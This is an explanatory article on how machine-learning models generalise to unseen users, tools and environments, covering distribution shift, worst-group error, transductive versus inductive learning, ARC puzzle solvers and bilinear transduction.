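# How learned models generalise to users, tools and environments they were not trained on

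## What does it mean for a user, a tool or an environment to be unseen?

In machine learning, generalisation is a model's success on cases that were not in the data it learned from. A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It maps inputs to outputs, such as a customer's viewing history to a predicted rating, a photograph to a label, or a written request to a command. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit a set of examples, the training data. In deployment, the inputs may come from customers, programs and places that had no part in that data. A user, tool or environment is *unseen* if it was absent from the training data.

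A film recommender predicts from a customer's past viewing whether that customer will like a given film. An automated office assistant is an example of an agent, a system whose outputs are actions. It receives requests such as "move my Tuesday meeting" and issues commands to email and calendar programs. Eventually the recommender will have to serve a new customer, and then a new country, and the assistant will have to work with a calendar program that did not exist when its training ended.

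The standard theory starts from an easier situation. Dughmi (2025), in *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)*, sets it out for supervised learning, where the training data are pairs of inputs and correct outputs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). A loss function ℓ scores each prediction, for instance 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The usual assumption is that training and test cases all come independently from one unknown probability distribution D. The generalisation error of a model f is then its expected loss on a fresh case from D:

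L(f) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

The training error is the loss averaged over the n training examples. It usually understates the loss on new examples, because the algorithm sets the parameters to make the training error small. Testers therefore hold back some records from training and measure the loss on those.

For the recommender, that means shuffling all the ratings and setting a tenth of them aside. Nearly every customer will then have ratings on both sides of the split. The score is a fair estimate of how well the system predicts further ratings by existing customers, but it may be a poor guide to how well it predicts ratings by new ones.

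New groups need a different definition. The literature calls a group a domain, and a domain can be a customer, a hospital, a website or a country. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) describes the data as the result of two draws: first a domain d from a distribution over domains (call it Q), then a case from that domain's own distribution P_d. The error for new groups is an average of averages:

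R(f) = E_d∼Q [ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼P_d [ ℓ(f(x), y) ] ]

The outer average is over groups, so a million ratings from one customer still count as a single draw from Q. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) accordingly treats the number of domains a learner must observe separately from the number of data points. The two numbers can differ greatly. In *WebGym* (2026), a training collection for agents that operate websites, about half of the 292,092 tasks come from only 20 of the 127,645 websites.

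### Holding out groups instead of records

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives an invented example of what goes wrong when a tester splits data by record. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each supplies ten recordings. If the tester hides one recording at random, the model can reach 100% accuracy by matching that recording's speed to the other nine from the same person and copying the diagnosis, so the test measures how well the model recognises people it has already seen. If the tester hides all of one person's recordings, accuracy drops to about 50%, because the slow healthy person's speed falls between those of the two patients, and the fast patient's speed falls between those of the two healthy people.

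The effect also appears in real data. Saeb's group used smartphone recordings of 30 people doing six activities, such as sitting and climbing stairs. Splitting by record gave an error of about 2% however many people took part. Splitting by person gave an error of 27% with two people and 7% to 9% with all 30. The group also reviewed the literature and found that almost half of the comparable clinical studies had split by record. M. A. Little replied in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* that holding out people leaves an important problem unfixed. The stricter test can expose a model that has learned to recognise individuals, but it does not correct the model.

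*WebGym* applies the same principle to agents. Each of its 1,167 test tasks comes from a different website, and the training set contains no tasks from those websites.

When a model scores lower on whole groups held out of training, the new groups may simply be harder. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, gives the example of a model that counts heads of wheat, trained on European fields and tested on North American ones. If wheat grows more densely in the North American fields, the heads are harder to tell apart for any model, including one trained there. *WILDS* therefore keeps the test images fixed and compares two models, one trained with some data from the test regions and one without. The first was 63.3% accurate and the second 49.6%, so not having seen the test regions lowered accuracy by 13.7 points.

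### How new is new?

The smallest step is to a new individual from a known population, such as a new customer of a film rental company in a country where its recommender already serves thousands. A new population is a larger step, as when the company opens in a second country, where customers have different habits and the back catalogue is different. A new kind of thing is a larger step still. If the company starts to rent out video games, it has no past ratings for any of them, and half the facts it records about films, such as director and running time, do not apply.

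These degrees depend on both the case and the training set. A new calendar program is only a new individual for an assistant trained on dozens of calendar programs. A hospital's rota system comes from a new population if the training covered only consumer calendars. Any calendar is a new kind of thing for an assistant trained only on email. When a model has learned from much of the public web, testers often cannot establish that a program was absent from its training.

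*Mind2Web* (2023), an early dataset of tasks on real websites, similarly has three test sets that differ increasingly from its training data. The first has 252 new tasks on websites that also appear in training, the second has 177 tasks on new websites from familiar sectors, and the third has 912 tasks from two sectors, Information and Service, that the training data leave out entirely. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) tests a larger change, from training data made on six web applications to tasks on ServiceNow, a business platform unlike any of them. This closely resembles the hypothetical case of the assistant and its new calendar.

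A model can lose accuracy on a new population even when the labels stay the same. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested image classifiers on subtypes that were missing from training but belonged to broad classes the classifiers had learned. Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on three image collections but by only 7 to 13 on a fourth, so the degree of novelty alone is a poor guide to the size of the loss. The line between seen and unseen is also not sharp, because a group may be present in the training data but very rare, as Koh and colleagues point out.

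### What exactly has changed?

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training cases, p, and the distribution of the cases that arise in use, q. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines the usual kinds, and the recommender's second country can illustrate each.

- Covariate shift: q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y | x) = p(y | x). People there watch more crime series, but a customer with a given history likes the same films as a customer with that history at home.
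- Prior-probability shift, or label shift: q(y) ≠ p(y), while q(x | y) = p(x | y). Customers like a smaller share of what the service offers, but the liked films still look like liked films and the disliked ones like disliked ones.
- Concept shift: q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x), while q(x) = p(x). The same history now goes with a different verdict, perhaps because viewers there cannot stand dubbing.

A recommender without local ratings cannot detect concept shift from its inputs, because the viewing histories look exactly as they did at home even though the old rule has stopped working. In practice, different kinds of shift also occur together. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) attributes the popularity of the covariate shift and label shift assumptions to their intuitive appeal and easy computation, notes the criticism that neither is enough alone for common tasks, and analyses shifts that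 combine the two.

All these formulas require x and y to range over the same things before and after, so they don't cover some of the ways users and tools can be new. A recommender that stores a separate list of numbers for each known customer can fail on a new customer simply because it has no list for them, even if they come from exactly the same distribution as the old ones. The set of available actions can also change. If the new calendar program has a command for proposing another time, and no earlier program had one, the right output never occurred in training. Finally, the world may respond differently to a familiar action. In the old program "delete" removed an entry from the user's own calendar, while in the new one it also sends a cancellation to every guest. The request and the command look the same, but the different consequence affects what the assistant has to deal with next.

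### Why no method generalises without assumptions

Suppose a customer has rated four films. She liked two French comedies and disliked two American thrillers. Her ratings fit both "she likes comedies" and "she likes French films". These rules give different predictions for an American comedy, and the ratings don't favour either one. The assistant can face the same ambiguity. If the button that saves an entry has always been on the right and labelled "Save", its position and its label identify it equally well until a program puts "Save" on the left.

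The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, generalise this problem. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains them with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight possible bowls, and each is either tasty or not. A learner has tasted six. The other two could both be tasty, both not, or only one or the other tasty, which makes four combinations. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both bowls right in one combination, one bowl right in two combinations, and neither right in the last. If all four combinations count equally, every learner has an expected error of one half on the untasted bowls, even one that predicts the opposite of what its experience suggests.

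So a learner that does better than chance on new cases must favour some patterns over others before the data distinguish between them. This preference is its *inductive bias*. It may favour simple rules, rules that give similar answers to similar inputs or, in the assistant's case, words over positions.

How much the theorems matter in practice depends on the assumption that all four count equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this uniform weighting has no motivation and amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, does not claim that it describes the world either. He concludes that a learner performs well to the extent that it is aligned with the problems it faces, and that this alignment is always an assumption. He extends the point to cross-validation, which means choosing among methods by their scores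 on held-back data. Averaged over all possible problems, choosing the method with the *worst* score would do equally well. A test on held-out customers therefore also assumes that future customers will resemble them in the ways that matter.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, offer evidence that it is often sound to assume data will have simple patterns. Nearly all of the datasets that the no free lunch theorem averages over are random noise, which no short program can reproduce. Real datasets compress well, and neural networks favour compressible patterns. Networks designed for photographs generalised even on tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, that had no spatial structure and had been rearranged into images. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this sort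 of preference a soft inductive bias, meaning that the model can represent a great many functions but favours the simpler ones that fit the data.

This answers the pessimistic reading of the theorems better than it answers the question about unseen groups. Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish a problem on which a learner generalises poorly from test cases that lie outside the training distribution. Simplicity also cannot settle the case of the four films, because "comedies" and "French films" are about equally simple. Another thousand ratings of French comedies and American thrillers would not help, but ratings from people who love French dramas and hate comedies would, because they would show which sort of rule tends to hold across customers.

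### Averages and worst groups

Both error formulas above are averages, so they can be low even when some users get very poor service. Suppose 95% of the recommender's customers live in the first country, where its predictions are right 90% of the time, and 5% live in the second, where they are right 40% of the time. Overall accuracy is then 87.5%. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which covers using models to simulate survey respondents, describes a worse possibility, in which the estimate for every subgroup is wrong but the errors cancel out, so the estimated population mean is correct.

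Gaps in real systems are about this large. Koh and colleagues measured how accurately a model predicted the star ratings of product reviews by people who were all absent from training. The average was 71.9%, but for the tenth of reviewers with the worst results it was 53.8% or lower. A classifier of toxic comments averaged 92.2% and scored 56.0% on its worst demographic group. Those models were small by present standards, but newer work shows the same pattern. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) examined fake-news detectors, one of which averaged 88.65% and ranged from 97.37% on military stories to 75.00% on science. Two others averaged 91.58% and 91.63% but were 2.70 points apart in their weakest subject.

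Developers can train a model to minimise its loss on whichever group has the highest loss. In the *WILDS* experiments, this raised the toxicity classifier's worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%, but it brought no such benefit on the other datasets. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms and found improvements under only some kinds of shift, and a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and other important measures.

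Measuring worst-group error also requires named groups and data on each. A tester has no such data for a country the recommender has never served. The best the tester can do is hold out many known groups, look at the worst results as well as the typical ones, and assume that the recommender will do no worse in the new country than it did in the worst of those groups.

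## How does transductive learning differ from inductive learning?

Inductive learning infers a general rule from the training cases that can be applied to any later case. Transductive learning infers answers for particular test cases already at hand, without needing a general rule. Suppose the film company has just opened in its second country, and 5,000 people there have signed up and listed the films they have seen. An inductive learner would learn a rule that covers every customer the company might ever have, while a transductive learner would make predictions only for these 5,000 and could use all their lists to do it.

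### The two definitions

In *Noninductive Methods of Inference* (2006), Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, treats transductive and inductive learning as two different mathematical problems. Both start from m labelled examples, (x₁, y₁) to (xₘ, yₘ), and a set H of candidate rules, such as all the straight lines that could separate two classes of points.

In inductive learning, the task is to choose a rule f from H whose generalisation error L(f) is close to the lowest that any rule in H achieves. L(f) is the expected loss of f on a new case drawn from the distribution D.

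In transductive learning, the learner also receives u test inputs without their labels, xₘ₊₁ to xₘ₊ᵤ. The task is to choose labels ŷ for these inputs so that the average loss on them is as small as possible:

(1/u) Σⱼ ℓ(ŷⱼ, yⱼ), where j runs from m + 1 to m + u

The distribution D does not appear in this formula, because only u particular answers count.

Transductive learning still needs an assumption that connects the labelled cases to the unlabelled ones. *Explicit Learning Curves for Transduction and Application to Clustering and Compression Algorithms* (Derbeko, El-Yaniv and Meir, 2004) describes two versions. In the random-split version, the m + u inputs can be any collection, and the only randomness is in which m of them receive labels. In the independent-draws version, all the training and test cases are drawn independently from one distribution. Vapnik proved that an error guarantee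 that holds for every collection under a random split also holds for independent draws.

These guarantees require a random split between labelled and unlabelled customers, which is a strong condition. If the film company has ratings only from its first country, the labelled customers were not chosen at random, and the guarantees do not cover the 5,000 newcomers. A transductive learner can use the new customers' viewing lists, but it still has to assume that the link between lists and tastes is the same in both countries.

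Semi-supervised learning, like transductive learning, uses both labelled and unlabelled data. In his lecture slides *Transduction*, Mohri explains that a semi-supervised learner must make predictions for all points, most of which it has never seen, whereas a transductive learner only has to label the points it was given. In practice the two overlap, and Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien wrote in *Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006) that the distinction was not yet precise.

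### Why answer only the question at hand?

Vapnik's case for transduction rests on a general principle for solving problems: "do not solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". Chapelle, Vapnik and Weston, in *Transductive Inference for Estimating Values of Functions*, explain how ordinary learning violates this principle. It usually estimates a function from the data (the inductive step), then evaluates that function at the points of interest (the deductive step). But estimating a function means estimating its value at every point where it is defined, usually infinitely many. Someone who has little data and needs values at only three points is then using that data to estimate values at far more points than they need.

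Knowing the test points also simplifies the choice among rules. Two rules that give the same labels to all m + u points are interchangeable, even if they differ elsewhere. With two possible labels, there are at most 2ᵐ⁺ᵘ groups of interchangeable rules, even if H is infinite. Derbeko and colleagues point out that the learner can also inspect the unlabelled points and decide which groups to favour before it sees any labels. In the terms of the no-free-lunch theorems, it can fit its inductive bias to the points it has to label.

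Vapnik also bases an argument on how learning theorists prove their results. To show that a rule's training error is close to its expected error, theorists using the standard proofs compare its errors on two samples of equal size. Drawing two samples is equivalent to drawing one sample twice as large and splitting it at random, which is the transductive setting. They therefore obtain a transductive bound first and then loosen it into an inductive one.

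### A point whose label depends on the other points

Suppose point 0 on a line has the label A and point 10 has the label B. Each candidate rule is a boundary, with A to its left and B to its right. Vapnik's large-margin method chooses the labelling whose boundary can stay farthest from the nearest point, whether that is a training point or a test point. This puts the boundary in the middle of the widest gap between neighbouring points.

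| Test points | Gaps between neighbours, from 0 to 10 | Boundary | Label of point 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 | 2, 2, 2, 4 | 8 | A |
| 4, 6, 8 | 4, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | B |

A fixed rule gives 6 the same label whatever else is in the batch, so no single fixed rule can give both answers. An inductive learner with the same preference for wide gaps uses only 0 and 10 to set its boundary, so it puts the boundary at 5 and labels 6 as B both times.

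The transductive answers make sense if each class forms a cluster, with empty space between the clusters. In the batch 2, 4, 6, the point 6 ends an evenly spaced chain that starts at 0. In the batch 4, 6, 8, it is part of a chain that ends at 10. If the classes do not form clusters, the positions of the test points do not indicate their labels, and moving the boundary into the widest gap can just as easily make the predictions worse.

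The method also labels all three test points A in one batch and all three B in the other. Vapnik recommends a constraint that keeps the proportions of the two labels among the test points similar to those in the training data. Half of the training points here are labelled A, so the constraint would rule out both of these labellings.

Adding a new point can also change earlier predictions. If the batch contains only 4 and 5, the widest gap runs from 5 to 10 and both points are A. If the batch also includes 8, the widest gap runs from 0 to 4, and both 4 and 5 become B. A company using such a method would have to repeat the calculation whenever a customer signed up, and might have to withdraw predictions it had already made.

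### Early evidence that the test points help

Vapnik reports a test on data from a 2001 competition to predict whether molecules would be active as drugs. The data had 1,909 training molecules and 634 test molecules, each described by 139,351 yes-or-no features. The competition's winner scored 68.1%. A support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, scored 74.5% when it learned inductively. The transductive version, which also used the test molecules during learning, scored 82.3%, a larger gain than the inductive version had made over the winner. Because there were far more features than labelled molecules, many rules fitted the labels equally well.

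Chapelle and colleagues tested a different method, which treats the unknown test values as adjustable numbers. It chooses values that keep the overall error low when each training and test case is predicted from the rest, while staying close to the predictions of ridge regression, a standard inductive method. On Boston house prices, with 481 training cases, the transductive method's error fell as the number of test cases grew. Ridge regression did not benefit from more test cases because it predicts each one separately.

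Their results on classification were more modest. With 317 training images and 2,000 test images, the transductive method separated the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 with an error of 4.7%, compared with 5.5% for a support vector machine. On six smaller datasets, it beat the best of three competing methods four times, by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, tied once and lost once. These experiments, now more than twenty years old, show that test inputs can carry useful information, but the gain varied greatly between datasets.

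### Filling in one blank

Much of the recent theory concerns a simpler case, in which the learner has to make only one prediction. Dughmi presents it as a game of filling in the blank:

1. An adversary chooses n examples with their labels.
2. Chance selects one of the n labels, each with equal probability, and hides it.
3. The learner sees everything else, including the input whose label is missing, and predicts the label.

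In the *realizable* setting, the adversary must choose labels that some rule in H fits perfectly. The learner's error is the probability of a wrong prediction on the worst dataset the adversary could have chosen. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems*, write it as follows for a learner A, a set S of n inputs and a true rule h:

ε(n) = max over S and h of Prᵢ [ A(S, labels of all points except xᵢ) ≠ h(xᵢ) ]

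The adversary chooses the dataset but not which label is missing. A learner can therefore do well if it would predict incorrectly for only a few of the n labels that could be missing.

Dughmi illustrates this with axis-aligned rectangles, whose sides run parallel to the axes. Suppose a customer likes a film exactly when its running time lies in one range and its release year in another. On a chart of running time against release year, the films she likes are those inside a rectangle. The learner knows that there is a rectangle but not where it is.

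An obvious method, choosing any rectangle that fits the visible labels, can fail whichever label is missing. Suppose she dislikes all n films because her rectangle lies in an empty part of the chart. A tiny rectangle around the film with the missing label fits all the visible labels. A learner that chooses this rectangle will predict, wrongly, that she likes the film.

Choosing the smallest rectangle that fits the visible labels avoids the problem. This rectangle never extends beyond the true one, so it never includes a film she dislikes. It can wrongly exclude a film she likes only if that film alone determines one side of the smallest rectangle around all the films she likes. A rectangle has four sides, and its counterpart in d dimensions has 2d, so at most 2d of the n possible blanks lead to an error. The probability of a mistake is therefore at most 2d/n, or 4% for 100 films on a two-dimensional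 chart.

In ordinary inductive learning, any rectangle that fits the training data has error at most of order d/n with high probability. The learner must choose its rectangle before it sees the test point. In the transductive game, the choice can depend on the test point, so a careless method can choose a rectangle that misclassifies that point.

### When the two kinds of learning are equivalent

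The usual mathematical model of inductive learning is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. It assumes that training and test cases come from the same distribution, and it requires the learner, with probability at least 1 − δ, to produce a predictor whose expected loss is at most ε. Dughmi shows that in the realizable setting, with losses between 0 and 1, the PAC model and the fill-in-the-blank game are equivalent up to small factors. The proof converts each kind of learner into the other.

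A PAC learner can play the game by training on n examples drawn at random from the visible ones, with repeats allowed, and applying the resulting predictor to the blank. If the draws could also include the blank, the PAC guarantee would limit the expected loss to ε + δ. Such draws miss the blank about 37% of the time (1/e), so the average loss in those cases can be at most e times as large, or about 2.7(ε + δ).

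The opposite conversion uses symmetry. When the training and test cases all come from one distribution, each is equally likely to be the test case, just as each label in the game is equally likely to be missing. A learner with error ε in the game therefore has an expected error of ε on a fresh case. To get a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, one can train the learner on several separate batches and keep the predictor that does best on a few held-back examples. The number of batches needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

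The equivalence is less certain in the *agnostic* setting, where no rule in H has to fit perfectly and the learner's score is its loss minus that of the best rule in H. This difference can be negative, so good results in some cases can offset bad ones in others, and a small average no longer limits the loss in the cases that matter. Dughmi reports that the game might require up to about 1/ε times as many examples as PAC learning, a factor of 100 if ε is 1%. Researchers have ruled out such a gap for two labels, and Dughmi conjectures that it can be eliminated more generally.

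All of these results assume that the test case comes from the same source as the training cases, so they cover another customer from the first country but give no guarantee for a customer from the second country.

#### Why one test point changes only the viewpoint

A transductive learner for a single test point takes the training data S and the point x and returns a label g(S, x). With S fixed, g(S, ·) is a function that returns a label for every x, which is what an inductive learner produces. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz use this to turn any such transductive learner into an inductive one, whose function labels each x as the transductive learner would if x were the test point. Dughmi compares this to currying, a programming technique that rewrites a function of two inputs as a function of one input that returns another function.

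Suppose, for example, that the widest-gap method receives its test points one at a time. For point 4, the gaps are 4 and 6, so the boundary falls to the right of the point and the label is A. For point 6, the gaps are 6 and 4, so the label is B. Every point below 5 becomes A and every point above 5 becomes B, so the answers together form the inductive rule with its boundary at 5.

### When the difference becomes real

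When there are several test points, currying no longer removes the difference between transductive and inductive learning. Fixing the training data leaves a function of the whole batch, which doesn't always reduce to a function of one point. This is why the point 6 could be labelled A in one batch and B in another.

Transduction does not guarantee a large advantage over induction. Derbeko and colleagues noted that no formal result at the time showed transduction to be easier. *Improved Generalization Bounds for Transductive Learning by Transductive Local Complexity* (Yang, 2023) gives more recent bounds for the realizable setting with two labels and at least as many test points as training points. The bounds depend on the VC dimension v of H, the largest number of points that the rules in H can label in every possible way. For a learner that picks a rule with no training errors, the test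 error is at most of order v·log(m/v)/m. Even the best transductive learner cannot do better than order v/m on the hardest problems. Rectangles in d dimensions have a VC dimension of 2d, so this limit is of the same order as the inductive error given above. On the hardest problems, seeing the test points therefore does not make the error fall at a fundamentally faster rate as training data grows. Gains like the one on the drug data depend on test points whose arrangement reflects their labels.

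Transductive and inductive learning can also differ with a single test point if the learner must return a rule from H. Theorists call such a learner *proper* and an unrestricted one *improper*. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz construct a problem that only improper learners can solve efficiently. In an illustration of this problem, a catalogue has 1,000 films, and 500 of them are on a secret list. The correct answer for a film on the list is the entire list, and the correct answer for any other film is "not listed". H contains one rule for each possible list of 500.

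Suppose every question, in training and in testing, concerns a film that is not on the list. An improper learner can answer "not listed" every time and always be right, but a proper learner must use a rule from H, and every rule in H lists 500 films. Training on 20 different films shows only that those 20 are not listed. If the proper learner picks 500 of the other 980 at random, it will include about 245 of the 500 unlisted films and so be wrong about half the time. The number of examples a proper learner needs grows with the size of the catalogue. In an infinite version of the problem, no proper learner succeeds, while an improper one still needs only a few examples.

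A transductive learner can avoid the difficulty even if it uses a rule from H for each answer. For each question, it can pick a different list that fits the training data and leaves out the film in question, so no single rule in H gives all the answers. Dughmi therefore describes transductive learners as "improper by default", and reports that all known general-purpose methods for learning problems with many labels use the transductive game. The restriction to a given form matters in practice when people want the rule itself, for instance to inspect or publish it.

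### Other uses of the word

Several fields use "transductive" and "inductive" for different contrasts.

| Field | Transductive | Inductive |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical learning theory | The learner has the test inputs in advance and answers only those | The learner produces a rule for any later input |
| Graph learning and recommendation | Every user, item or node in the test also appeared in training | The model can handle users, items or nodes that were absent from training |
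| Puzzle solving | The model outputs the answer directly | The model writes a program that produces the answer |
| Transfer learning | The task stays the same, but the inputs come from a new domain without labels | The task changes, and some labels are available for the new one |

The terms cause the most confusion in graph learning, where they refer to what the model can accept as input, not whether it forms a rule. *Inductive Link Prediction*, part of the manual for the PyKEEN software library, describes this usage for knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities, such as a film and its director. The task is to predict missing links. The setting is transductive if all the entities in the test were in the training graph. It is fully inductive if the test uses a separate graph of new entities, and semi-inductive if new entities join the old graph. In PyKEEN's inductive settings,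 every *type* of link must still have occurred in training.

The same system can be inductive in the graph-learning sense and transductive in Vapnik's. Suppose the film company trains one of PyKEEN's inductive models on a graph of the customers and films in its first country. The model describes each entity by the types of links attached to it, then updates that description using the descriptions of neighbouring entities, so it has no separate parameters for each customer. Bahi (2026) explains in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that all nodes share the same update, so a single trained model of this kind can run on a graph of any size or shape. The company can therefore give the model a graph made up entirely of customers and films from the second country, which makes the model inductive in the graph-learning sense.

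But the model receives this whole new graph before it makes any predictions. Its prediction for one customer can depend on which other customers are in the graph, just as the label of point 6 depended on the rest of the batch. This is transductive in Vapnik's sense because the model makes predictions for a given set of cases together, even though its parameters came from an earlier inductive stage.

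A recommender that stores a separate list of numbers for each known customer is transductive in the graph-learning sense. It can still be inductive in Vapnik's sense, because training produces a fixed rule for every pairing of a known customer with a known film, without using information about which pairings will be tested. "Identity-bound model" is a clearer name, because the system has separate parameters for each known user, item, node or tool, and therefore none for a new one.

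## When is it better to answer a case directly than to infer a rule?

Vapnik's principle favours answering directly whenever someone needs only a few answers. But his argument leaves out that people can check a rule against known examples, reuse it and combine it with other rules. An experiment with visual puzzles shows that which approach works better on unfamiliar cases depends on the problem.

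### Writing a program or predicting the answer

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now usually called ARC-AGI-1, is a set of puzzles François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle typically shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for instance by filling in each closed shape. The solver must then produce the output for a new input grid. The rules vary widely, so memorising old puzzles helps little.

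In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained two copies of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 language model on the same artificial puzzles. One copy, the program writer, learned to write Python code that turns the input grids into the output grids. The other, the direct predictor, learned to write the missing output grid directly. To make the puzzles, the researchers wrote 100 programs, each of which solves one ARC puzzle and generates new input grids for it. Other language models then altered and combined these programs to produce 100,000 new puzzles with known solutions.

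On a new puzzle, the program writer produces many programs, runs each on the example grids and discards any that gets an example wrong. It then applies one of the remaining programs to the test grid. Sometimes no program passes, whereas the direct predictor always gives an answer but has no comparable way to check it. The combined system therefore uses a program if at least one fits the examples, and otherwise uses the direct prediction.

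The table gives the percentage of 400 public test puzzles that each system solved within two attempts.

| Set-up | Program writer | Direct predictor | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 puzzles, designed by a weaker language model | 11.07 | 13.50 | 19.50 |
| 100,000 puzzles, designed by a stronger one | 18.78 | 15.25 | 26.50 |
| Larger training set and more computing per puzzle | 38.00 | 43.00 | 56.75 |

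The first two rows are the fairest comparison. In the third, the direct predictor had some extra training puzzles of its own and used test-time training, which here means updating its parameters on each puzzle's examples before answering.

The model that wrote programs and the model that predicted answers directly solved mostly different puzzles, so combining them helped. To check whether this difference was due to chance, Li and colleagues repeated the training from many random starting points. Models that wrote programs tended to solve the same puzzles as each other, and so did models that predicted answers directly. The form of the answer therefore affected which puzzles a model solved, even when the network and the puzzles were the same.

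A second collection, ConceptARC, sorts its puzzles by concept. The model that writes programs was better at counting, which takes a line or two of code, and at puzzles that combine several concepts. The model that predicts answers directly was better at judging whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical, which is harder to define in code. In theory the two models should converge with unlimited training data, because the network is flexible enough to learn either task. The differences therefore reflect what each can learn from limited data.

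About 9% of the programs that fit the examples still gave the wrong test output. As with the four films, several rules can fit the same few examples. A majority vote among the programs that fit would have removed about half of these errors.

Newer systems passed these scores long ago, but both approaches remained in use. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the report on that year's contest, found that all the top systems combined the two, while the best systems using only one scored around 40%. The next contest used a harder collection, ARC-AGI-2. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) identifies the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly revises a program for one puzzle in response to feedback, as the main theme of the organisers' 2025 report. The strongest examples evolved Python programs. But direct predictors had led the reported results on private test puzzles.

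### Turning an unfamiliar input into a familiar combination

Direct comparison with known cases can also help when an input lies outside the range of the training data. Suppose the film company had 3,000 customers in month 0, its opening month, 6,000 in month 1 and 12,000 in month 2, and it wants a prediction for month 3. Month 3 is two months after month 1. The data already include month 1 and a two-month gap, from month 0 to month 2, so only the combination of the two is new.

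| Starting month | Customers one month later | Customers two months later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| 1 | 12,000 | ? |

If one row is a multiple of the other, the missing cell must be 12,000 × 12,000 / 6,000 = 24,000, which is right if the number of customers keeps doubling.

Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, turned this idea into a general method called bilinear transduction. It describes a new input x by a training example x′, the anchor, and the difference x − x′. The prediction is a sum of p products:

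h(x) = f₁(x − x′)·g₁(x′) + … + fₚ(x − x′)·gₚ(x′)

Two neural networks compute f and g. During training, the algorithm learns to predict one training example's output from another training example and the difference between the two. For a new input, it picks a training example as an anchor, choosing one whose difference from the input is close to a difference in the training data. The method is transductive in a looser sense than Vapnik's, because it uses particular training examples to answer each case but does not need the test cases in advance.

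The method comes with a guarantee, which depends on three assumptions about a table with anchors as rows and differences as columns:

- Rank: the correct answers must equal a sum of p products of this form. In the customer table, p is 1.
- Coverage: if the table is divided into four blocks, the training data must cover three of them. Test cases may fall in the fourth.
- Non-degeneracy: the block that shares its rows and columns with the other two known blocks must contain enough independent information to determine the rest. In the customer table, this block is the cell with 6,000. If it were zero, the calculation would fail because it divides by that number.

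Under these assumptions, if the squared error on the training data is small enough, the squared error on the test data is at most κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴) times as large. κ is larger when the training data cover parts of the table more thinly, M is an upper limit on the size of the correct answers, and σ is smaller when the known block is closer to degenerate. Since κ is at least 1 and M is at least σ, the multiplier is never below 65. A small enough training error therefore ensures a small test error, but under this bound, predictions outside the training range could still be much less accurate than those inside it.

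The rank assumption fails if the company instead gains 3,000 customers every month. The numbers for months 0 to 2 are then 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000, and the same calculation predicts 9,000 × 9,000 / 6,000 = 13,500 for month 3, but the right answer is 12,000. Steady addition requires two products instead of one, and with p = 2 any number would fit the missing cell in this small table.

The method can only reach across gaps no longer than those in its data. The company's data contain no gap longer than two months, so the method could reach month 4 from month 2, but not month 5. In experiments on functions of one variable, Netanyahu and colleagues likewise found that predictions stayed accurate beyond the training range only for a distance about equal to the range's width. The method worked well on repeating patterns and much less well on a degree-eight polynomial.

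The tests also covered predicting where to grasp an object and controlling simulated robots. The table gives average errors on cases outside the training range. For the robot tasks, the last column gives the error of the expert that supplied the demonstrations.

| Task | New conditions | Ordinary network | Bilinear transduction | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a grasping point on a bottle, mug or teapot | Other positions, angles and sizes | 0.118 | 0.018 | – |
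| Reach a target | Targets on the other side | 0.036 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Push an object to a target | Targets on the other side | 0.258 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| Strike a ball with a slider | Ball masses of 5–15 instead of 60–130 | 0.469 | 0.149 | 0.105 |
| Move a ball with a robotic hand | Other target positions | 0.331 | 0.147 | 0.035 |

Anchors and differences were not enough by themselves. An ordinary network that received them without the bilinear form had an error of 0.159 on pushing and 0.112 on grasping. Bilinear transduction was also not always better than the alternatives. A simple linear model matched it on reaching, and with a different input encoding, the ordinary network had a lower error on the slider task (0.151 against 0.256).

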